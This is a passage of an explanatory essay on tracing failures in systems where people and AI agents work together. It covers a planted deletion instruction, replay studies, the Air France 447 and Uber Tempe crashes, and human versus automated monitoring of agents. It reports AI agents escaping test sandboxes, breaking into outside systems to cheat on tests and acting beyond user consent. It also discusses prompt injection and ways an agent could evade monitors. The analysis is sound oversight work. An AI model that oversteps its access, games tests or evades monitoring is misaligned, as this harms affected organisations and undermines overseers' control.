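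An employee then checks the log and finds no request to delete anything. This rarely happens with a legitimate deletion, say in 2% of cases, perhaps because someone made the request in an earlier session. It happens in 90% of misreadings and in every case of a planted instruction. The rule that the quadcopter used to update its confidence, known as Bayes' rule, works here too. Multiplying the number of cases by the probability of the evidence gives the cases that fit, and each cause's share is its part of their total:

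| Cause | Cases in 100,000 sessions | Log shows no request | Cases that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request | 100 | 2% | 2.0 | 27% |
| Misreading | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 60% |
| Planted instruction | 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 13% |

A misreading is now the most likely cause, but there is a 40% chance that something else caused the anomaly. The company doesn't have to know the cause before it acts. A planted instruction could affect other sessions too, so a 13% chance of one is a good reason to suspend the agent's permission to delete while staff investigate.

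More evidence can change the probability of each cause again. Suppose staff find that a complaint the agent read contained an order to delete accounts. If such an order turns up in 95% of cases with a planted instruction and in 0.1% of the others, the probability of a planted instruction rises to about 99%. Staff can find the order only if the log stores what the agent read as well as what it did.

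The frequencies are the weakest part of this calculation. A company is unlikely to know how often outsiders plant instructions. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the share for planted instructions in the table would be 61% instead of 13%. The list of causes also has to be complete, and the calculation can't show whether it is. If the fourth explanation accounts for two deletions in 100,000 sessions, and the log shows no request in 90% of those deletions, its share is 19% and the share for misreadings drops to 48%.

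### Replaying the session

To go beyond estimates, the company can reconstruct the session and test each explanation:

1. Put everything that both sides did into one record, in order of time. This should include the employee's changes to the accounts, which the agent's own log leaves out.
2. Add what each side could see at each moment. The employee saw a box labelled "closed" with no mention of deletion, and the agent saw 400 closed accounts with no reason given.
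3. Restore the situation before the deletion and replay it with the human input changed, for example with a more precise request.
4. Restore it again and replay it with the machine's choice changed, for example by having the agent ask before it deletes anything.

Almost any failure disappears if the investigator may change anything at all. The replacement should therefore be something that the person or the agent could reasonably have done with the information available at the time. The results then point to different places:

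| A reasonable change to the human input prevents the deletion | A reasonable change to the machine's choice prevents it | Where the cause probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | In the request |
| No | Yes | In the agent |
| Yes | Yes | In the combination, and either repair would do |
| No | No | In what each side could see, or in someone else's input |

People will disagree about what is reasonable. An agent with standing orders to delete closed accounts had little reason to ask first, unless 400 accounts was far more than usual. If 400 was normal, the best fix is probably a clearer label on the box.

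It also helps to look at what happened before the step that went wrong. In the invented air traffic example by Larwood and colleagues, the controller can't understand the software's recommendation in time. The earlier cause could be unfamiliar data or an overreaction to small changes in the data, and these need different repairs.

A replay needs a control, because an agent may behave differently the second time even if nobody changes anything. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restored failed runs to a randomly chosen step and repeated the agent's original action. The agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. The effect of a change is therefore a difference:

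effect = failure rate in unchanged replays − failure rate in changed replays

If the agent deletes the records in 8 of 10 unchanged replays and in 1 of 10 with a clearer request, the clearer request lowers the deletion rate by 70 percentage points. More than ten replays of each kind would make this figure more reliable.

When two changes overlap, their separate effects don't sum to their combined effect. Suppose a clearer request and a more careful agent each reduce the failure rate from 80% to 10%, and making both changes also leaves it at 10%. If the changes are made one at a time, the first gets credit for all 70 percentage points and the second gets none. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles interacting steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the credit over every possible order. Here it would give each change 35 points, which is a fair description of a failure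 that needed both an unclear request and a less careful agent.

An investigator examining planted instructions can keep the words and change only their source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) call this a provenance swap in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models were 23 to 93 points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory instead of their own reasoning. A company could check whether its agent treats an order in a complaint form differently from the same order typed by an employee.

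### What a replay cannot restore

A saved state can look complete but lack information that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always behaved the same as one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original.

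Comparing copies with each other would have missed this problem, and so would comparing final results, because they were the same in every run. The safest check is to replay a session unchanged and compare it step by step with the original. This may be impossible for an agent that runs on another company's model, because the provider may not offer a way to reproduce the model's answers exactly.

The world outside the agent is harder still to restore. The company can put 400 records back, but it can't unsend the e-mails that told customers their accounts had closed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn against removing a mistake from the agent's history while leaving its effects in place. The agent would then find 400 records missing with no deletion in its history, a situation that could never actually have arisen.

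The person is the hardest part of a session to replay. An employee who repeats the session already knows how it ended, and a simulated employee may behave differently from the real one. An investigator can establish what the employee typed and saw, but must rely on the employee's own account of what they meant.

### Finding the mistake by reading the log

Replay takes effort, so a language model that could find the mistake by reading the log would be useful. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

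Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes for each one. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. On the same task, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it received the whole log at once. Its best accuracy at finding the right step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy for steps was close to zero.

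The answers were more useful when combined across many failures. For the one system with enough failures to compare, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A company could therefore use such a model to decide which part of a system to improve, even if it can't trust the model's answer about a single session.

Newer models do somewhat better. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, reading one step at a time, found the right step in 32% of failures from automatically generated systems and 17% of those from a hand-built one. With the same method, GPT-4o had found it in 15–26% and 7–9%, respectively.

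None of these figures applies directly to the combined system of person and machine. In the collection by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a question and takes no further part, and the decisive error is always attributed to an agent. A model could therefore score 100% without checking whether the user's question was ambiguous.

The labels are also open to question. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) notes that labels for the first mistake are judgments, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows more than one step to share responsibility for a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found that always naming the last step agreed with the labels 67–96% of the time. The same study replayed 596 failures of agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. The agent took an action that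 put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11%). In most of the rest, it gave up while it could still have succeeded, so there may be no single step that caused the failure.

Canale and Soulis rerun failed tasks instead of relying on labels. They collected 62 failures from agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds for late deliveries. A second model read each failed run, chose one step and proposed a different action. The researchers then restored the run to that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue five times. The score is how much more often the agent succeeded than in replays that kept the original action.

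Grok 4.7 raised the success rate by 51 points, the most of the 13 models, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. This is encouraging because the diagnosis led to a working repair about half the time, but five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

In one of these runs, the agent sent the customer an inadequate e-mail. Nine of the models rewrote the e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one when nothing was changed. Two other models went back nine steps and had the agent look up an order, which worked in three of five attempts, compared with none without the change. Another model changed the amount of a refund, and the agent failed every time, although it succeeded in three of five unchanged replays from that step. The same failure therefore had at least two working repairs in different places, and a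 wrong diagnosis made the agent fail more often. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not be at the original cause.

Explaining a failure afterwards was different from preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45 points when it knew that a run had failed and could see all of it, but only 31 when it had to step in during the same run. The test used a fully predictable environment and no human user who changed their mind, so real support calls would probably be harder.

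### Air France 447

Accident investigators have applied the first two steps of the procedure for decades. Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected a disagreement between the measured speeds and the autopilot disconnected, but no message on the pilots' display clearly indicated this disagreement.

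The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute the plane was outside its safe range, and it stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

The warning then began to mislead them. Whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle as invalid and silenced the warning. That rule is sensible on a runway, but in this stall, pushing the nose down, the right response, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning, while pulling the nose up could silence it. At least twice, the pilot pulled up in response to the warning, and it stopped.

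This is a clear example of a misleading interaction between a person and a machine, but it can't have started the stall, which was already under way. By the time the captain returned to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, it was probably too late to recover.

The investigators also lacked part of the record. The flight recorders had stored the speed shown on the left-hand display, but not the speed on the right-hand display or the crossbars that guide the pilot's steering. The crossbars disappeared and returned several times, and may have made the pilots think they were doing the right thing. The investigators recommended recording both sides and adding a camera that films the instrument panel.

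Earlier incidents with other crews are a rough substitute for replaying the flight with different pilots. When speed readings were faulty, some crews also failed to react to stall warnings as expected and tended to think the warnings were false. This suggests that the first missed warning wasn't unique to this crew, though it doesn't explain why the pilot kept pulling up.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines data from the car with video of the operator. Put in order, the last seconds look like this:

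| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
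| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the car reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her.

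The operator later told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had recorded no activity, and her phone had been streaming a video for the whole trip. If the investigators had relied on her account, they might have blamed the tablet's design.

Nobody can rerun the crash with one factor changed, but several estimates approximate this. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system turned on. Uber had switched that system off during self-driving. In the simulations, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. According to Fortune (2019), Uber said its revised software would have started braking more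 than four seconds before the impact.

Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and both companies had an interest in the results. Even so, it seems likely that either an attentive operator or a better machine would have prevented Herzberg's death. If so, the cause was the combination of a car that depended on a person to handle emergencies and a person who behaved as if the car could handle them alone.

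### The dispute over blaming operators

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's choice of where to cross, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The agency "does not assign fault or blame", but readers can easily interpret a probable cause as a finding of fault. Streetsblog SF (2019) reported that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges against Uber and that the company had settled with Herzberg's family.

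There is a serious case for holding the operator responsible. Uber prohibited phone use, and she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB also told the US Senate that human error was directly linked to most of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018.

That last figure doesn't show who could have prevented those deaths. The Tempe crash would count as human error too, although automatic braking would probably have avoided it. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, criticised the operator but also called the crash "predictable and avoidable", because people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos.

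A useful test is whether another trained operator in the same seat would have done the same, and the only way to know is to look at recordings of other operators. Streaming a video throughout a trip sounds unusual, which would count against the operator who did it. But if many others were also on their phones, dismissing one operator would have done little for safety.

Reports on Air France 447 show how much the emphasis can vary. Under the headline *'Faulty data misled pilot' in 2009 Atlantic Air France crash*, The Independent wrote that both pilot errors and faulty readings had led to the crash. The French investigators described a combination of human and technical factors. Such an explanation is more useful than a single cause to someone who has to repair a system, as long as it comes with a list of changes that would have made a difference.

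### Agents that left their test environments

When an anomaly involves an AI agent, people often suspect the machine first. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes incidents from July and August 2026. In the first, two OpenAI models were working on a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. In another, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an internet connection that its testers hadn't meant to provide and looked up the answers on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

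Both agents pursued the goal that people had given them, and both cheated, but the two incidents belong in different rows of the earlier table. Kimi K3's testers could have prevented the cheating by closing the connection, and the model could have prevented it by solving the problem as intended. OpenAI's testers could hardly have closed a hole that nobody knew about, so the models' choice to break in looks like the clearer cause. It would still matter what the testers had told the models about staying inside the sandbox, because an agent that ignores a prohibition needs a different fix from one that never received it.

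TechTarget traces several of the incidents to such unintended openings or to configuration errors, which are human input even though no one gave a command. Anthropic disclosed three more cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. One had gone unnoticed for months, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of it left to replay.

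## Dividing the monitoring between people and software

The telephone company can monitor the agent with staff, software, or both. Staff often know things that no log contains, but they also change the calls they watch. Suppose a supervisor follows calls live and steps in whenever the agent seems about to close the wrong line. If the supervisor steps in 30 times in a month, nobody knows how many of those closures would have been mistakes, because none of them took place. The company can count complaints about the closures that went ahead, but to judge the supervisor, it would also have to call those 30 customers and ask what they had wanted.

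A refusal also changes the rest of the call, because the agent may then try something else. From then on, the log describes the combined behavior of the agent and the supervisor, and a different supervisor might have allowed the first action. A human monitor is therefore one more source of human input. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating such variation only as a liability, because few of the usual safety measures would work without it. A supervisor who ignores the script and rings the account holder is an example of useful variation. The log should still record who stepped in and when, or the company will credit the agent with the supervisor's work.

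### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what happens to people who watch machines, and draws on industrial plants and aircraft. Its main irony is that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the human operator. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, along with the job of checking that the automation works.

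That operator gets little practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, but the skill fades without use, and someone out of practice may overshoot in both directions. Operators tend to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also need to know the current state of the process, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An employee who takes over a support call halfway through doesn't have that time, and may ask the customer to restart a phone they have already restarted twice.

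Citing earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge states that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A person also can't check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster and weighs more factors than they can. At best, the person can judge whether the results look acceptable.

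Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who supervise automation lose skill and awareness of the situation, so they perform worse when they have to take over. The operator in the Tempe crash, who looked up about a second before the impact, is an extreme case. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least experience.

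Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and the half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens. People overseeing software agents more often have too much to read.

### An experiment with hidden mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, wrong and failed an automatic check in two, and wrong but passed the check in the remaining two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

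They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden mistakes that had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own, but often not the kind that could reveal the mistake. In one task, the agent's code for a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the mistake in 35 cases and recognised what it meant in 30 of those.

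Counting a reviewer's clicks would be a poor way to measure attention, because it would make some of the best reviewers look idle. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others. They went without typing for 62% of the time on the first group of tasks and 43% on the second.

A visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure. They fixed 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though only six people were in that group. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if more had been at stake.

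### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Bainbridge and argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires. Agents can take actions that nobody tested, so someone has to judge those actions as they happen. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than that person can read them, so the person falls back on shortcuts, such as approving whatever sounds fluent. The agent also does the work that used to keep the person's skills fresh. If developers then train the agent on people's approvals, careless approvals will reinforce summaries that are easy to skim, and oversight will get even worse.

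Most of the evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from studies of technologies other than AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies after exposure to AI, brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot, and decades of research on older automation. Their evidence on agents includes developer interviews, a workshop paper, blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post.

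The interviews, reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), were with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The two papers share an author. Some developers treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but they also set limits before the agent started and planned the work with it, rather than only approving its requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study, several practitioners said they skipped the agent's written reasoning or gave up reading it because it took too much time or attention.

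This is decent evidence that people take shortcuts when they oversee agents, but it doesn't show that their abilities decline. To show that, researchers would have to test the same people without an agent, before and after months of overseeing one. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success at fixing hidden mistakes, although Mitchell and colleagues' argument suggests that frequent users should do worse. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with. Success rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Reviewers can apparently improve, at least over an hour or two and with feedback that real work seldom provides.

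One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but how fast people adapt is an open question.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest seem worth trying even if the decline turns out to be small. They include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and reviewing a finished batch of actions instead of each one separately. Another is planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would destroy the operator's trust in it. The company could avoid this by telling staff that some requests are tests and revealing which ones afterwards.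 Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to rate staff.

### Anthropic's comparison of people and software

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see.

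That figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Suppose 3 in every 100 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who rejected three at random without reading any, and that person would catch on average only 3% of the dangerous ones. If dangerous requests are rarer, the perfect reviewer would approve even more. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they look harder at plans. But a plan offers more to disagree with, and a user may reject a harmless one because they want something else.

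Measuring attention requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request on the screen, but it never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. For comparison, Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a program reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026.

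| Measure | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands caught | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) | 89% (937 of 1,053) |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue, although each session contained only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different testers. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the misses, because the testers missed about 83% even at the start.

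Adding the testers' approval to the automated check would have achieved very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The two together would have caught 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%, and somebody would have had to answer every request.

The experiment has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked during the study, so a high catch rate could partly reflect blocking too much. In its earlier account of building auto mode, Anthropic reported a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The company also benefits when customers let agents run for longer. Even so, if real users caught five times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 68% of them.

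The comparison of real sessions is much weaker. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also don't show how often each kind of session was flagged.

In the earlier tests, automated review missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history. The support agent that sold a data pack to a customer who muttered "OK" made the same kind of mistake. Human reviewers usually read the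 agent's explanations of its actions, but developers can hide them from the reviewing program so that a persuasive explanation doesn't influence it. Anthropic does this, and the program did worse in its tests when it could see the agent's messages and tool results.

### Four ways to share the work

Suppose the support line handles 1,000 calls a day, the agent takes ten actions per call, and an employee needs 30 seconds to review one action. The table uses a false alarm rate of 0.4% for automated review and assumes that 0.8% of actions are irreversible. Both rates come from other kinds of agent, so they are only a rough guide here.

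| Arrangement | Staff time per day | Delay | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review every action | 83 hours | Five minutes per call | Mistakes that look routine |
| Staff review 2% of calls afterwards | 100 minutes | None | Faults that happen only once |
| Software reviews every action and passes doubtful ones to staff | 20 minutes, plus time for real faults | Little, except for doubtful actions | Misread consent, and anything else the software consistently fails to recognise |
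| Staff review only irreversible actions | 40 minutes | 30 seconds for each such action | Small harms that add up, and actions wrongly classed as reversible |

Reviewing every action would take about 12 full-time employees, who would approve nearly everything and probably soon stop reading. This level of review makes more sense for an agent that takes a few important actions a day.

Reviewing a random sample of calls can catch faults that recur. If a fault affects 5% of calls, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one affected call on the first day. If the fault occurs in only one call, the chance is 2%, and the review comes after the harm has happened. Sampling can also reveal what the software misses. The calls it flags include only its correct detections and false alarms, so staff have to estimate its misses from calls it didn't flag.

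Automated review with escalation takes the least staff time here, but the handoff is a weak point. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to document what an agent may do and how people supervise it. For agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when they are uncertain, the paper locates the risk at the handoff. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user must then judge the most doubtful actions with the least recent practice, which is Bainbridge's irony again. The paper also holds that a bank can't claim that people supervise an agent if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. That is a good rule, but an auditor would need review times or planted errors to apply it, because a high approval rate alone doesn't show that acceptance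 was reflexive.

If staff review only irreversible actions, small harms can add up. The agent can reverse an unwanted $5 charge, but if 200 customers never notice theirs, they lose $1,000 in total. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) would also require confirmation for ambiguous actions and those outside the agent's usual scope. It recommends explicitly choosing a form of oversight for each type of consequential action, such as payments, deletions and changes to permissions. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) instead set oversight by task, and would give AI full authority over low-risk work such as basic customer support. That seems too coarse for an agent that can both explain a bill and permanently close a line.

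For the support line, software could check every action. Staff could approve line closures and listen to a random sample of the calls that the software didn't flag. Closures are rare enough for staff to read each request properly, and adding a few requests with deliberate mistakes would show whether they do.

### Can anyone monitor advanced AI?

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that no monitor, human or machine, can do the job well enough for advanced AI. Much depends on what the job is. Yampolskiy defines the monitorability of a system A as the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which advanced capabilities it might show:

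M(A): I → P(U)

I is the set of possible inputs, U is the set of potential advanced capabilities, and P(U) contains every combination of those capabilities. Ten capabilities already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the monitor has to find the right combination for every input before anything happens.

Yampolskiy gives many reasons why reliable monitoring is impossible. New abilities can appear abruptly as systems grow. A system might cooperate only until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating, or behave differently when someone is watching. An attacker can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) that no efficient test will find. Machines also act faster than people can react, so a supervisor may not understand enough in time to intervene.

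The paper says less about ordinary human unpredictability, but some of its points are relevant. It quotes Ganguli and colleagues, who observe that an ability may remain unknown until somebody happens to provide an input that brings it out. Thousands of customers will try things that no tester thought of. The paper later adds that people can teach a system new skills after release, which makes earlier assessments out of date, and that attackers can manipulate the system's inputs. It also predicts a growing imbalance, with advanced systems able to monitor people who can't monitor them.

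This is a strong case against promising to foresee everything, though not a proof. Yampolskiy doesn't derive the impossibility from the definition, and some of his support is only analogy, such as a comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He also concedes that people may be able to predict specific capabilities. The partial remedies he lists include complete logs, simple programs that detect abnormal behaviour, and a "gatekeeper" that checks people's commands and asks them to rephrase risky ones.

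Detecting a particular fault is a much smaller task than the one in the definition. An agent might start charging customers without consent because of a misheard word, a badly written policy, a planted instruction or a backdoor. A program that compares every charge with the recorded agreements will flag any charge that lacks one, without anyone having to foresee the cause. If it runs before the charge goes through, it can prevent the harm.

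Some of Yampolskiy's reasons still limit this kind of detection. An agent that could alter the record of agreements could defeat the check, so the record has to be somewhere the agent can't write to. An agent that could tell which calls staff would review could behave well only in those, so staff should pick them at random after the calls have ended. Someone also has to think of the rule beforehand. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, they used a vulnerability nobody knew about, so no rule could have named it. A rule against any contact with outside systems could still have raised an alarm, but only if the monitor recorded the connection.
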